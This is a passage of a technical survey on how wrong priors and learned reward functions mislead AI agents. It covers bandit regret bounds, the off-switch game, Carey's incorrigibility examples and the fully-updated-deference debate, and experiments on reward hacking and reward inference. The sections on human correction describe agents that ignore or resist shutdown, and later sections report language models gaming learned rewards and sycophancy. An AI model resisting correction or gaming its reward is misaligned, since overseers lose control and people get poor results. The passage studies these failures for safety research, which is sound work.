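If the right function is on the list, misleading evidence rarely does lasting damage. *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) proved that if p is the agent's current probability for the true model, the average of 1/p stays constant as evidence arrives, so p has at most a 10 percent chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value.

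### What evidence cannot correct

No evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose the user cares about comfort, but the program lists only price and speed as possible goals, so comfort has a probability of zero. The program expects a user who cares about speed to pick the express nine times out of ten, and one who cares about price to pick it once in ten. This user picks it seven times out of ten because it usually has the best seats. Each express journey multiplies the odds on speed by 9, and each other journey divides them by 9, so if the odds start even, they reach 6,561 to 1 after ten journeys. The program is now almost certain that the user cares about speed, and it will buy an express ticket even on a day when there is only standing room.

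An agent can also learn a lot about the world without learning anything about values. The program might learn exactly when every train arrives and still not know which column the user cares about. If it gets no evidence about values after deployment, its prior over utility functions stays as the designers wrote it. Evidence also never changes the odds between two candidate utility functions that predict the same observations.

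### How evidence can make an error larger

Evidence that will eventually correct a prior may first make the error worse. Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the reference belief and 1 in a million under the agent's.

| Evidence in favour of the hypothesis | Reference belief | Agent's belief | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
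| 1 million to 1 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion to 1 | 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

At about 32,000 to 1, the reference belief reaches 0.97, while the agent's reaches only 0.03. The ratio between the two odds is about 1,000 in every row. This ratio hardly matters when both probabilities are close to 0 or both are close to 1, but matters a great deal in between.

Suppose the hypothesis is that this user would regard a certain action as a disaster. The action is worth 1 to most users and −100 to the few who would, and refraining is worth 0. Acting is the better choice as long as the probability of disaster is below about 1 in 100. Before any evidence arrives, acting is the better choice under both the reference belief and the agent's belief, so the agent's error causes no loss. Then the agent receives a warning that is 1,000 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Refraining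 is now better under the reference belief, but the agent still acts, and its expected loss under the reference belief is about 49.5.

Evidence this strong is rare. Suppose every user who would regard the action as a disaster gives the warning, and so does 1 in 1,000 of the others. Under the reference belief, a warning then comes in about 2 of every 1,000 cases. After the agent has listened for a warning, the average distance between the two beliefs over all cases is still about 0.001, and the expected loss is about 0.1.

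*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind. If two beliefs agree about how likely each observation is under each hypothesis, updating both on the same data at most doubles the distance between them on average. The average is taken over the data that one of the two, the reference belief, predicts. A bound on the average gives little protection to the rare user who would regard the action as a disaster, because that user always gives the warning and the agent always ignores it.

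### Brittleness

Simchowitz and colleagues fix both priors before the data arrive. Owhadi and Scovel's first set of results covers the case where someone chooses the alternative prior afterwards, to fit the data. They consider every prior that shares a finite number of features, such as a few averages, with the one in use. Under general conditions, some of these priors lead to conclusions as far apart as the problem allows, however many data points there are. This does not happen if the class of priors has only a finite number of adjustable parameters.

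Choosing a prior after seeing the data can have this effect. For example, a user makes 20 choices between two trains, and every hypothesis on the program's list treats each one as a coin toss. Someone then adds a hypothesis that predicts exactly those 20 choices and gives it a prior probability of 0.001. The old hypotheses gave that sequence a probability of about one in a million, so the new hypothesis gets a posterior probability of 99.9 percent, yet it can recommend anything for the next journey. With only ten choices, its posterior would have been 51 percent, so the extra data made the conclusion more fragile.

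Owhadi and Scovel concede that the worst priors "look nasty", but regard them as a sign of real instability because the number of such priors grows with the number of data points. Limiting how improbable the data can be under any hypothesis removes this instability. But a strict limit also prevents learning, since an agent learns only when some hypotheses predict the data much better than others.

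Their later results concern an endless stream of random data. To converge on the truth, an agent must give some probability to the region around it, and an arbitrarily small change in the prior can remove that probability. Christian Hennig, commenting on their post, found this unremarkable. He argued that people can choose their priors, though not how nature generates the data, and that anyone who takes a possibility seriously will not choose a prior that rules out everything near it.

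Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a prior that gives every region some probability is robust if the set of possibilities is compact and includes the truth. If the set has no limits, every prior gives some regions almost no probability. If the set doesn't include the truth, their results suggest that even a smooth and sensible prior is not robust, to a degree that depends on how wrong the model is.

Hennig's objection is convincing when the designers can list every goal that might be right. If the list omits the right goal, choosing a more sensible prior over the same list doesn't help.

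### Learning by trial and error

Some agents act many times and learn from the results. In the standard model, called a bandit problem, the agent picks one of several actions at each step and sees only that action's reward. Thompson sampling is a popular algorithm for such problems. At each step, the agent:

1. draws one candidate at random, according to its current probabilities;
2. takes the action that is best under that candidate;
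3. uses the reward to update its probabilities.

An agent that is 75 percent sure of the speed column therefore acts on it three times out of four. Its other choices give it a chance to find out that it is wrong.

Liu and Li studied how the prior affects the algorithm's regret, which is the total reward an agent misses by not always taking the best action. They analyzed problems with two actions and two candidates, in which no single observation can change the odds by more than a fixed factor. If the agent initially gives the true candidate probability p, its regret over T steps is at most proportional to √(T/p) when p is small and to √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. They also constructed problems in which regret grows at these rates, so the bounds' dependence on T and p cannot be improved in general.

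In their hard case for a small p, the agent learns only from the action it seldom takes. Action 1 gives a reward slightly more than half the time if the first candidate is right and slightly less than half the time if the second is. Action 2 gives a reward exactly half the time under both. The first candidate is right, but the agent gives it a probability of 0.01, so at first it takes action 1 only about once in 100 steps and learns nothing from the other 99. If the actions' chances of a reward differ by 0.035, always taking action 1 for 10,000 steps would give about 350 more rewards than always taking action 2. The agent usually tries action 1 too few times to correct its belief, and it misses most of those 350 rewards.

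Regret also includes reward lost through ignorance, so Simchowitz and colleagues isolated the loss caused by the wrong prior. They compared Thompson sampling started from the reference prior with Thompson sampling started from a wrong one, averaging over the reference prior. If the rewards of the best and worst actions differ by at most B at each step and the two priors are at distance d, the average total rewards over H steps differ by at most 2H²Bd.

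1. Given the same history, the two agents' action probabilities differ by at most the distance between their current beliefs.
2. On average, that distance is at most 2d.
3. Adding this up over H steps gives a probability of at most 2Hd that the agents' histories differ.
4. Different histories can differ in total reward by at most HB, and 2Hd × HB = 2H²Bd.

This bound is tight up to a constant. For rewards between 0 and 1, Simchowitz and colleagues constructed priors for which the difference is about H²d/2, a quarter of the bound. Their construction requires a long horizon, many more actions than steps, and a d much smaller than 1/H.

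They also analyzed a more optimistic version, in which the agent draws k candidates and takes the action with the highest value under any of them. Both the bound and the worst case are then k times as large. Some algorithms have no such bound. For example, if an agent takes a particular action whenever its prior gives that action any chance of being best, an arbitrarily small change in the prior can change everything the agent does.

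The prior matters less over time, because an agent that gives the truth even a tiny probability will eventually find it. But Simchowitz and colleagues point out that a news site may get only a few chances to recommend articles before a new user leaves. They propose learning the prior from earlier users. In a simulation with six actions and ten steps per task, an agent that learned only the average reward of each action earned much less reward than one with the correct prior. An agent that also learned how the rewards vary together came close to matching the correct prior after 5,000 exploratory tasks, not counting the reward it gave up while exploring. In the families of priors they analyzed, the bound on the number of exploratory tasks needed grows fourfold when the permitted error halves.

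In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), Cai, Namkoong and colleagues replace the explicit prior with a model trained to predict the next outcome, and bound the agent's average regret by that model's prediction error on past data. Both methods need records of many similar tasks, so neither helps with a one-off system.

### A better bound for an exact planner

An agent that plans perfectly is less sensitive to its prior than one that uses Thompson sampling. Before it starts, such a planner chooses a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every history it might observe. Let V_i(π) be the expected total reward of policy π if candidate i is right, including the benefit of anything the agent learns along the way. The planner picks the policy that maximises

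Σ_i p_i V_i(π).

This is a single choice among policies, so the one-shot bound of 2Bd applies with policies in place of actions. Under any candidate, two policies can differ by at most B at each step, or HB in total, so replacing B with HB bounds the expected loss by 2HBd.

| Steps (H) | Bound for Thompson sampling | Bound for an exact planner | Most the agent could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
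| 10 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 100 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 500 |

The table assumes B = 1 and d = 0.001. Beyond 500 steps, the bound for Thompson sampling guarantees nothing. The difference arises because the one-shot proof requires the agent's choice to be the best one according to its own belief. A planner's policy meets this condition, but Thompson sampling takes actions that look worse by design, so its bound must allow for every change in the agent's behaviour, whether or not the agent expected the change to matter.

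A planner that receives no feedback can lose the full 2HBd by repeating the worst one-shot error at every step. The bound also applies to the warning example, where a policy states what to do if there is a warning and what to do if there isn't. In that example, H = 1 and B = 100, so the bound is about 0.2, twice the actual expected loss.

The planner bound assumes exact planning, which usually requires far too much computation. It also assumes that the agent knows what observations to expect under each utility function. If the agent might be wrong about this, each hypothesis has to combine a utility function with an account of how the evidence arises. An agent with the right probabilities for the utility functions but the wrong account of the evidence can then be at distance 1 from the reference belief.

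### When actions determine the evidence

Liu and Li assume that the truth is on the agent's list. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out what Thompson sampling does when the truth is not on the list. Their example is a firm that chooses between a high and a low price and has two models of demand. The following revenues illustrate two of their cases.

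| | Case 1: high price | Case 1: low price | Case 2: high price | Case 2: low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True average revenue | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Model that recommends the high price | 6 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Model that recommends the low price | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In case 1, each model correctly predicts revenue at the price it recommends. If the firm happens to charge the low price often enough early on, it sees revenues of about 5, as the low-price model predicts, and eventually stops trying the high price. It can then lose 1 per period forever. Dai and colleagues call this case self-confirming, and chance determines which model the firm settles on.

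In case 2, each model overestimates how well its recommended price will do, so charging either price produces evidence for the model that recommends the other. The firm switches between the two prices forever, however much data it collects, and its total loss again grows in proportion to time.

Dai and colleagues also describe a harmless pattern, in which one model fits the results of both actions better and ranks the better action higher. The agent then settles on that model and performs well, although the model is not exactly right.

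### Human correction as evidence

A person who switches an agent off provides evidence that the agent's plans are bad. Unlike most evidence, this is something the agent may be able to prevent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason not to disable its off switch.

In their game, a robot does not know the value U that its plan has for a human. The robot can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide. A rational human who knows U allows the plan if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative.

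Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human blocks the plan exactly when it would do harm. In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The robot's expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability both to U being positive and to U being negative. The human's decision is useful information, and free information never makes a good decision maker worse off on average.

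The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If it knew U exactly, it would gain nothing, and it would lose something if the human ever made a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. In their model of imperfect humans, mistakes become less likely as the stakes rise, and the robot waits only if it is uncertain enough to outweigh the risk of a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the human first communicates a preference but is only partly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

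The robot's decision to wait therefore depends on its own prior. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by treating the robot's belief about U as subjective. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision 5 percent of the time, and the robot gives the harmful case a probability of 0.01 instead of the correct 0.1. The overconfident robot values acting at 9.7 and waiting at about 9.4, so it acts without waiting for the human who could have corrected it. Under the correct probability, acting is worth 7 and waiting 8.45, so the expected loss from acting is 1.45.

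### When a misspecified agent ignores the off switch

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives examples in which an error removes any reason for the agent to defer. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing what it is. In these examples, a safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which value is correct and tells the agent what to do. In 10 percent of cases, the agent's reward function has a sign error, so it believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

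The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because both values it considers possible are above 1. In 5 percent of all cases this loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the human does. Adding an off switch that the agent can ignore changes nothing, because the agent values being off at 0.

Carey then tried several repairs.

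- If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the human can order the safe action first and then shutdown. A working agent earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.
- If the agent can avoid the situation in which the switch works, a faulty agent does so, and the average is negative again.
- A large reward for shutting down makes even a working agent shut down, so it achieves nothing.
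- A reward exactly equal to what the agent expects to earn by continuing works if avoiding the switch costs the agent a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts.

Carey remarks that a wrong prior would cause the same problems. We can calculate from his numbers how wrong it would have to be. Suppose the reward function is correct and the agent assumes the human follows the best policy 99 percent of the time and picks at random otherwise. An order to take the safe action is then 199 times as likely in the −50 case as in the other case. The agent disobeys if its posterior probability for the −50 case is below 1/52, which happens if its prior was below about 1 in 10,000.

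That is far from the even odds in Carey's example. But if the correct probability were 1 in 1,000 and the agent's were 1 in 20,000, they would differ by less than 0.001. After the order, the correct probability of the −50 case would be 0.17, and the agent's would be 0.01. The agent would disobey, with an expected loss of 7.6.

The theorem behind the off-switch game does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the agent interprets the human's decision correctly. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when something else has already gone wrong, so the button should not depend on a correct prior and reward function. He recommends a small, simple module whose code engineers can verify. It should be able to override the agent, and the agent should have no incentive to remove it, even if much of the rest of the system is misspecified.

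Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, gave three conditions under which shutdown keeps the expected value to the human from being negative. The agent must shut down when the human asks, the human must ask whenever continuing is worse than stopping given what they know, and stopping must be no worse than neutral on average. The first two conditions ensure that the agent stops whenever continuing is worse, so the human does at least as well as if it always stopped.

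This guarantee does not depend on the agent's prior, but it requires a well-informed human to supervise the agent all the time. Carey and Everitt also found that no existing algorithm gives an agent an incentive to accept correction in every plausible toy example.

### The debate over fully updated deference

Even if an agent defers at first, it may stop once it has learned enough. *Updated deference*, a page from the alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes this problem, which is known as fully updated deference.

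Suppose an agent thinks three utility functions are equally likely and that people know which is right. If it acts at once, its best option is a compromise worth 4 under each. If it lets people switch it off, they will achieve 6 under the right function, so it prefers being switched off to acting at once. But if it can watch people until it knows which function is right and then act, it expects to achieve 9. It therefore has a reason to resist being switched off before it has finished, and it can foresee this from the start.

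If one of the three functions is right and the agent can identify it, people should be glad to let it continue. If all three are wrong, the agent still expects to score 9 on one of them, and nothing people do will persuade it that its list is wrong. When evidence cannot show which function is right, the agent maximises the mixture utility.

The agent defers to people only because it thinks that what they do depends on which function is right, and this also lets it learn the function by watching them. If designers made it believe that it could not learn this way, it would lose its reason to defer. The Arbital page suggests that an agent would instead need to believe that its own reasoning will reach the wrong answer, even after taking that belief into account. When the page was written, nobody had found a satisfactory way to build this into an agent.

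In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander illustrates the problem by describing an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It has a reason to listen to people about the colour, because it is unsure which one they prefer, but it has no doubts about the paperclips.

In *Updated deference is not a strong argument*, Ivan Vendrov works through Arbital's example and argues that it is not a strong reason to reject uncertainty about utility as an approach to alignment, although the approach may have other insurmountable difficulties. Paul Christiano identified the main disagreement in a comment on the post. Uncertainty does not keep an agent open to correction once the agent has updated on all the evidence, so designers still need a learning procedure that gives the right answer in the limit. Many researchers expect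 the prior to be wrong or the data to be insufficient to identify human values. They want an agent that accepts correction so that they don't have to solve that problem.

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. The Arbital page accepts that most of the problem would be solved if designers could write a prior that leads to the right values after enough evidence. Deference based on uncertainty is useful while an agent is learning, but it cannot protect people from errors that remain after the agent has learned.

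### Ranking deference above the task

If an agent's deference depends on its prior, designers can try to make deference a separate objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utility functions: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, and the weights fall steeply enough that earlier objectives take priority over later ones.

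The condition that makes the agent wait for approval shows how this works. Waiting scores 1 on deference and acting without approval scores −1, so acting costs 2α₁. By acting, the agent could gain at most 2α₃ in truthfulness, α₄ in reversibility and 2Bα₅ in task value, if the task is worth between −B and B. It therefore always waits if

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

This condition does not include the agent's belief about whether the human knows better. A wrong prior over what the task is worth can lead the agent to propose a bad plan, but not to carry it out without permission. This depends on the limit B on the task's value, since an unlimited value could outweigh any fixed weight on deference.

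The agent also has to learn to measure each objective and will make mistakes. Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the agent's planning. The guarantee weakens quickly over many decisions because one factor in the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. If each step counts for 1 percent less than the one before, this factor is about 170 for 100 steps and 2.3 million for 1,000, so the errors would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

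Nayebi also proves that accepting correction is not enough to make an agent beneficial. To show that people benefit, he assumes, as Carey and Everitt do, that people switch the agent off whenever they should. When the agent acts over many steps, he also requires the expected task value, as long as nothing goes wrong, to be at least B. His formula suggests that this means the value of a single step, which cannot exceed B. If so, the expected value must equal B exactly, and the guarantee leaves no room for error.

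A fixed ranking also prevents experience from correcting the designers' mistakes, a drawback that *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes for built-in prohibitions. The paper treats a prohibition as the limit of an ever stronger prior, so later experience cannot undo it, even if the designers prohibited the wrong thing. This also protects the agent from bad training. In the paper's model, an agent that learns its rules from experience can correct a mistake, but it can also lose good rules if it later trains where only finishing the task is rewarded.

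## What have experiments with learned reward functions found?

Engineers usually train one model to predict how people would score an action, then optimise an agent against the model's scores. They rarely list possible utility functions with a probability for each. The model, called a learned reward function, corresponds to a belief that puts all its probability on one utility function. It gives each action a single number and doesn't show which other functions fit the data almost as well. An agent that maximises a probability-weighted mixture of utility functions also acts on one function, but its remaining uncertainty can give it a reason to ask people for more evidence, which an agent with a single model lacks.

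The assumptions behind the training act as the prior. Designers choose which functions the model can represent, how strongly training penalises complicated ones, and how people's answers or actions are assumed to reflect their values. These choices largely determine an action's score when there is very little data about it, but hardly matter when there is plenty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a penalty on complexity pulls a model's predictions for low-risk and high-risk cases together. If the predictions end up nearly equal, no later decision rule can separate the cases.

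Experiments with learned rewards test what happens when an agent's estimate of its goal is wrong. They test errors in an explicit prior only indirectly, because the experimenters do not write down a distribution over utility functions and then alter it.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Suppose a support program can send a customer the standard reply, worth 5, or delete the customer's account, worth 0. Its training data come from human staff, who sent the standard reply 999 times out of 1,000 and deleted the account once. The learned reward function scores the standard reply correctly at 5 but gives deletion a 6. Its mean squared error on the data is only 0.001 × 6² = 0.036, but an agent that maximises the learned reward deletes every account and loses 5 each time compared with sending the standard reply.

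A short argument shows how large the loss can be.

1. If action a makes up a share p_a of the data and the model's error on it is e_a, the mean squared error is at least p_a e_a². The error on that action is therefore at most √(MSE / p_a).
2. An agent that misjudges every value by at most η loses at most 2η.
3. The loss is therefore at most 2√(MSE / p), where p is the share of the rarest action the agent might take.

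For the support program, the limit on the loss is 2√(0.036 / 0.001) = 12. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the designers would need a mean squared error of 0.0000025. If the staff had used both actions equally often, the same guarantee would have held with an error 500 times larger.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, proved a sharper version for agents that face many situations. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action loses at most 2√(C − 1) times the root mean squared error. C is the average of 1/p over situations, where p is the probability in the data of the rarest action that some function in the model class would rank first in that situation. If the data never include such an action, C is infinite and there is no guarantee.

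Their measure of error excludes anything that shifts the reward for every action in a situation equally, since this cannot change the agent's choice. A model can therefore have a large average error and cause no loss. This suggests training the model on differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, rather than on the rewards themselves. Lee and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 prompts with 1,000 language model responses each, using three existing reward models in turn as the true reward. With 512 labelled responses per training prompt, training on differences reduced the loss by 9.7, 13.0 and 24.0 percent.

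In some of their simulations, the method led to worse choices than training on the rewards themselves. This happened when the data seldom contained two actions of different value in the same situation and the rewards had no common shift to remove. Training on differences also cannot make up for missing data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling* (2026) notes that if the pool of examples for people to label leaves out a feature direction that the best policy uses, no choice of examples from that pool can recover it.

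### How training finds rare errors

Measurements by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) established that a language model's true reward degrades as it is trained harder to maximise a learned reward, an effect called over-optimisation. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) lists later work that found reward hacking, meaning high scores with poor true results, when language models, automated benchmarks and written marking criteria supplied the scores. It also cites a study by Zhang and colleagues that traced the harm to the highest-scoring outputs, which the original model seldom produces.

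Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a simple case of this. A model gives a good output, worth 0, almost all the time and a bad output, worth −1, with probability ε. The learned reward scores the good output correctly but gives every bad output +γ. Training multiplies each output's probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, so a larger β means stronger optimisation. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, the learned reward's mean squared error on the original model's outputs is only 0.004.

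| Optimisation pressure β | Share of bad outputs after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

They also prove a general bound. Regret, the shortfall from a model trained on the true reward, is at most

(β / 2) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error.

The variance is measured on the outputs that people labelled. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability after training and its probability in the labelled sample, whether the model is trained on the learned reward, the true reward or any weighted average of the two. In the example at β = 10, the variance is about 0.004, but the coverage factor is about 957, so the bound is 19. The actual regret is about 1.6, which includes a penalty for departing from the original model.

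Labelling more outputs from the original model helps little. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the original model, and a label corrects the reward only for the output it describes. After 71,000 labels, about half of the bad outputs are still unlabelled, and by their theorem there is a 95 percent chance that the model trained at β = 10 still gives a bad output at least 72 percent of the time.

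The proposed solution, envelope sampling, collects labels on outputs that training might lead the model to produce. It samples each output in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible trained model would give it. In the same example, about 1,500 labels give a 95 percent chance of correcting every bad output. In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), labels on the original model's outputs left the reward hacking in place, while labels on envelope samples reduced it.

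The method needs a limit on how far the true reward can be from the learned one. Dandapanthula and colleagues admit that designers usually cannot verify this limit. The limit acts as another prior, and if it is too small, the samples may miss the outputs that matter.

*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) connects coverage to an explicit prior. Its agent plans with a learned model that approximates a Bayesian mixture of possible environments. The errors are in the model's predictions of what will happen, not in the reward, but the planner still tends to choose branches where the model is too optimistic. If the average training error is η, the agent's policy visits some branch κ times as often as that branch appears in the training data, and the true environment has prior probability w, the error can grow to the order of κη/w, which is 100,000η when κ = 100 and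 w = 0.001.

The two kinds of rarity don't always multiply. The rare environment's small prior probability amplifies the error, through the factor 1/w, only to the extent that the agent's observations show that it is in that environment. Evidence can therefore turn an error that was harmless in training into a harmful one, as the warning did when it raised the probability of a rare disaster.

Suwandi also gives a bound that holds even when the data have some gaps. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's estimated value is at most the probability of entering a poorly covered branch, plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the training error. A branch missing from the data can therefore add only a little error if the agent is unlikely to enter it.

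### Measuring the loss exactly

In most applications, nobody can compute the regret because that would require scoring every option. In *Fidelity Regret*, Flynn (2026) chose a problem small enough to score every option, the design of genetic circuits that make living cells compute simple logical functions. Each design combines three or four measured components from one of five libraries, which cover three organisms. A simulator that needs little compute scores a design by how far apart its "on" and "off" outputs are. Reference simulators score other properties, such as how well the two outputs separate when individual cells vary, how much the circuit slows the cell's growth, and how fast it responds.

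The cheap simulator is fixed, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent optimises a wrong score, without the further effects of learning that score from data. For each combination of library, circuit layout and reference, Flynn:

1. scored every design with both simulators, covering 21,362 designs in all;
2. found the design that the cheap simulator ranks first;
3. subtracted its reference score from the best reference score of any design;
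4. divided the result by the range of reference scores, so that 0 means the best design and 1 the worst.

Regret averaged 0.369 over 72 combinations. It was at least 0.5 in 25 of them and zero in only 6. Regret depended heavily on which property the reference measured. In the yeast library, it averaged 0.113 for the quality of the signal across cells and 0.801 for growth.

The low-compute simulator is a proxy that leaves out the burden a circuit places on the cell. As a result, its top designs had a median rank at the 55th percentile for growth, hardly better than designs chosen at random.

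Flynn then had language models propose designs over several rounds and showed them the low-compute simulator's scores. When the models repeatedly refined their designs, average regret rose each round, from 0.602 to 0.691, 0.714, 0.727 and 0.742. In an evolutionary search, it rose from 0.605 to 0.718 over three rounds, then fell to 0.711. The samples were small, and the 95 percent intervals for the first and last rounds of refinement overlap.

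Regret did not rise consistently when the models proposed many designs and kept the one with the best proxy score. It fell from 0.901 to 0.782 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and barely changed for Claude Opus 4.5, going from 0.880 to 0.885. Flynn concludes that regret rises only when the models see the scores. But regret started near 0.9, which left little room for it to rise.

Flynn ran a control experiment to test whether search itself caused the regret. The experiment used one yeast circuit and scored the same proposals, selected in the same way, against two references. The low-compute simulator's top design has a regret of 0.771 under the growth reference, but it is the best available design under a reference that measures how well the outputs separate.

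| Search pressure | Regret measured by growth | Regret measured by output separation |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.558 | 0.313 |
| Second | 0.575 | 0.291 |
| Third | 0.623 | 0.248 |
| Fourth | 0.628 | 0.233 |
| Highest | 0.674 | 0.199 |

In both columns, as the agent searches harder, its regret moves towards that of the design that scores highest on the low-compute simulator, so more search hurts when that design is bad and helps when it is good. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that the loss comes from the error in the score, and that search only determines how much of that loss the agent incurs.

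The comparison of models fits this explanation. Over 44 matched cases at the highest search pressure, Opus 4.5 found the cheap simulator's top design in 86.4 percent of runs, and Haiku 4.5 in 60.0 percent. Opus therefore scored higher on that simulator, but its regret was also higher by 0.053. The evidence for a difference in regret is weak, because the 95 percent interval runs from 0.001 to 0.105. Flynn excluded a third model, Sonnet 4.5, because about 80 percent of its responses hit the length limit before it completed a usable design.

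A search that stops before finding the low-compute simulator's top design can do even worse than that design. Flynn ran two standard optimisation algorithms in 16 settings and measured the results by growth. In 7 of them, even the lower end of the 95 percent interval for the search's regret was at least as high as the top design's regret.

Flynn also trained models to predict the gap between the approximate score and the reference score, so that an agent could correct for it. For signal quality, these models explained 52 to 97 percent of the variation on randomly chosen test designs, but a median of only 21 percent on the designs that the optimisation algorithms returned. A designer who tested the correction only on random designs would have trusted it too much, as the designer of the support program did. The models for growth did better on the returned designs, explaining a median of 74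 percent of the variation.

Checking the leading candidates directly worked well. A rule that spent 34 percent of the budget on scoring the approximate simulator's top designs with the reference came within 0.016 of the best achievable regret on average, while relying on the simulator alone fell short by 0.305. Flynn chose the 34 percent using the same data, so the rule may do less well elsewhere. It also requires a reference that designers have the resources to consult.

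The exact figures apply only to the designs Flynn enumerated, which ignore component order. Allowing every order would give 432,372 designs. In eight cases where Flynn checked all the orders, regret remained positive but changed by 0.273 on average, and the worst case fell from 0.999 to 0.123. The reference scores are also predictions from measurements of single components, since nobody tested whole circuits in a laboratory. Some of the regret comes from a difference in goals, because growth and signal strength are different properties, and some comes from a less accurate model of the same property.

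### Learning goals from people's behaviour

A program can also infer a reward function from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, but it needs a model of how people act on their values. Programs usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that people choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. Schwarzer and colleagues point out that many pairs of goals and behaviour models can explain the same actions. They describe reward inference as "highly brittle" when the behaviour model is wrong, citing Skalse and Abate (2022) and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan.

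*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one negative result and one positive one. The negative result covers problems with a continuous range of actions. For any data and any assumed model of human behaviour, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error in its parameters more than half the largest possible.

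In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the program infers whether the person prefers low or high numbers. If the person picks 0.9, the program infers a strong preference for high numbers. But suppose people who strongly prefer low numbers are a billion times as likely as the model assumes to pick a number within a window a trillionth wide around 0.9. They still land in that window less than once in 1,000 choices, so the model describes them almost perfectly. Yet a choice of 0.9 is now overwhelming evidence that the person prefers low numbers. As with the brittle priors of Owhadi and Scovel, someone has to design the error around data they have already seen.

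The positive result rules out such quirks by requiring the logarithm of an action's probability to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a constant c. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. The average squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's actual behaviour and the model, so making the divergence a hundred times smaller makes the bound on the typical error ten times smaller. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that does not meet the condition.

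Hong and colleagues' experiments support the positive result. In three small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. In a game about landing a spacecraft, the program had to infer where the landing pad was. The researchers recorded ten people playing, trained a policy to imitate them, and moved the program's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred location became steadily more accurate, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the inferred reward.

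These tests were easy because each had only one unknown number to infer, and Hong and colleagues assumed that the data were enough to identify it. They also measured the error in the learned reward, not the loss from optimising it. They explain that even a small difference between the learned and true rewards could be amplified in some new environments, so they could not bound the loss without knowing where the agent would act. A program can therefore pass their test and still cause a large loss, like the support program that deletes accounts.

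An earlier study, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021), compared the harm from irrational behaviour with the harm from misunderstanding it. When the program knew the kind of irrationality, inference sometimes improved. When it wrongly assumed noisy rationality, the damage was much greater than any difference between the kinds of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they don't notice a larger one further away. A program that assumes they considered both will conclude that the two rewards are worth about the same.

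Programs can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't account for this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is the worst possible for their true goal among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite goal.

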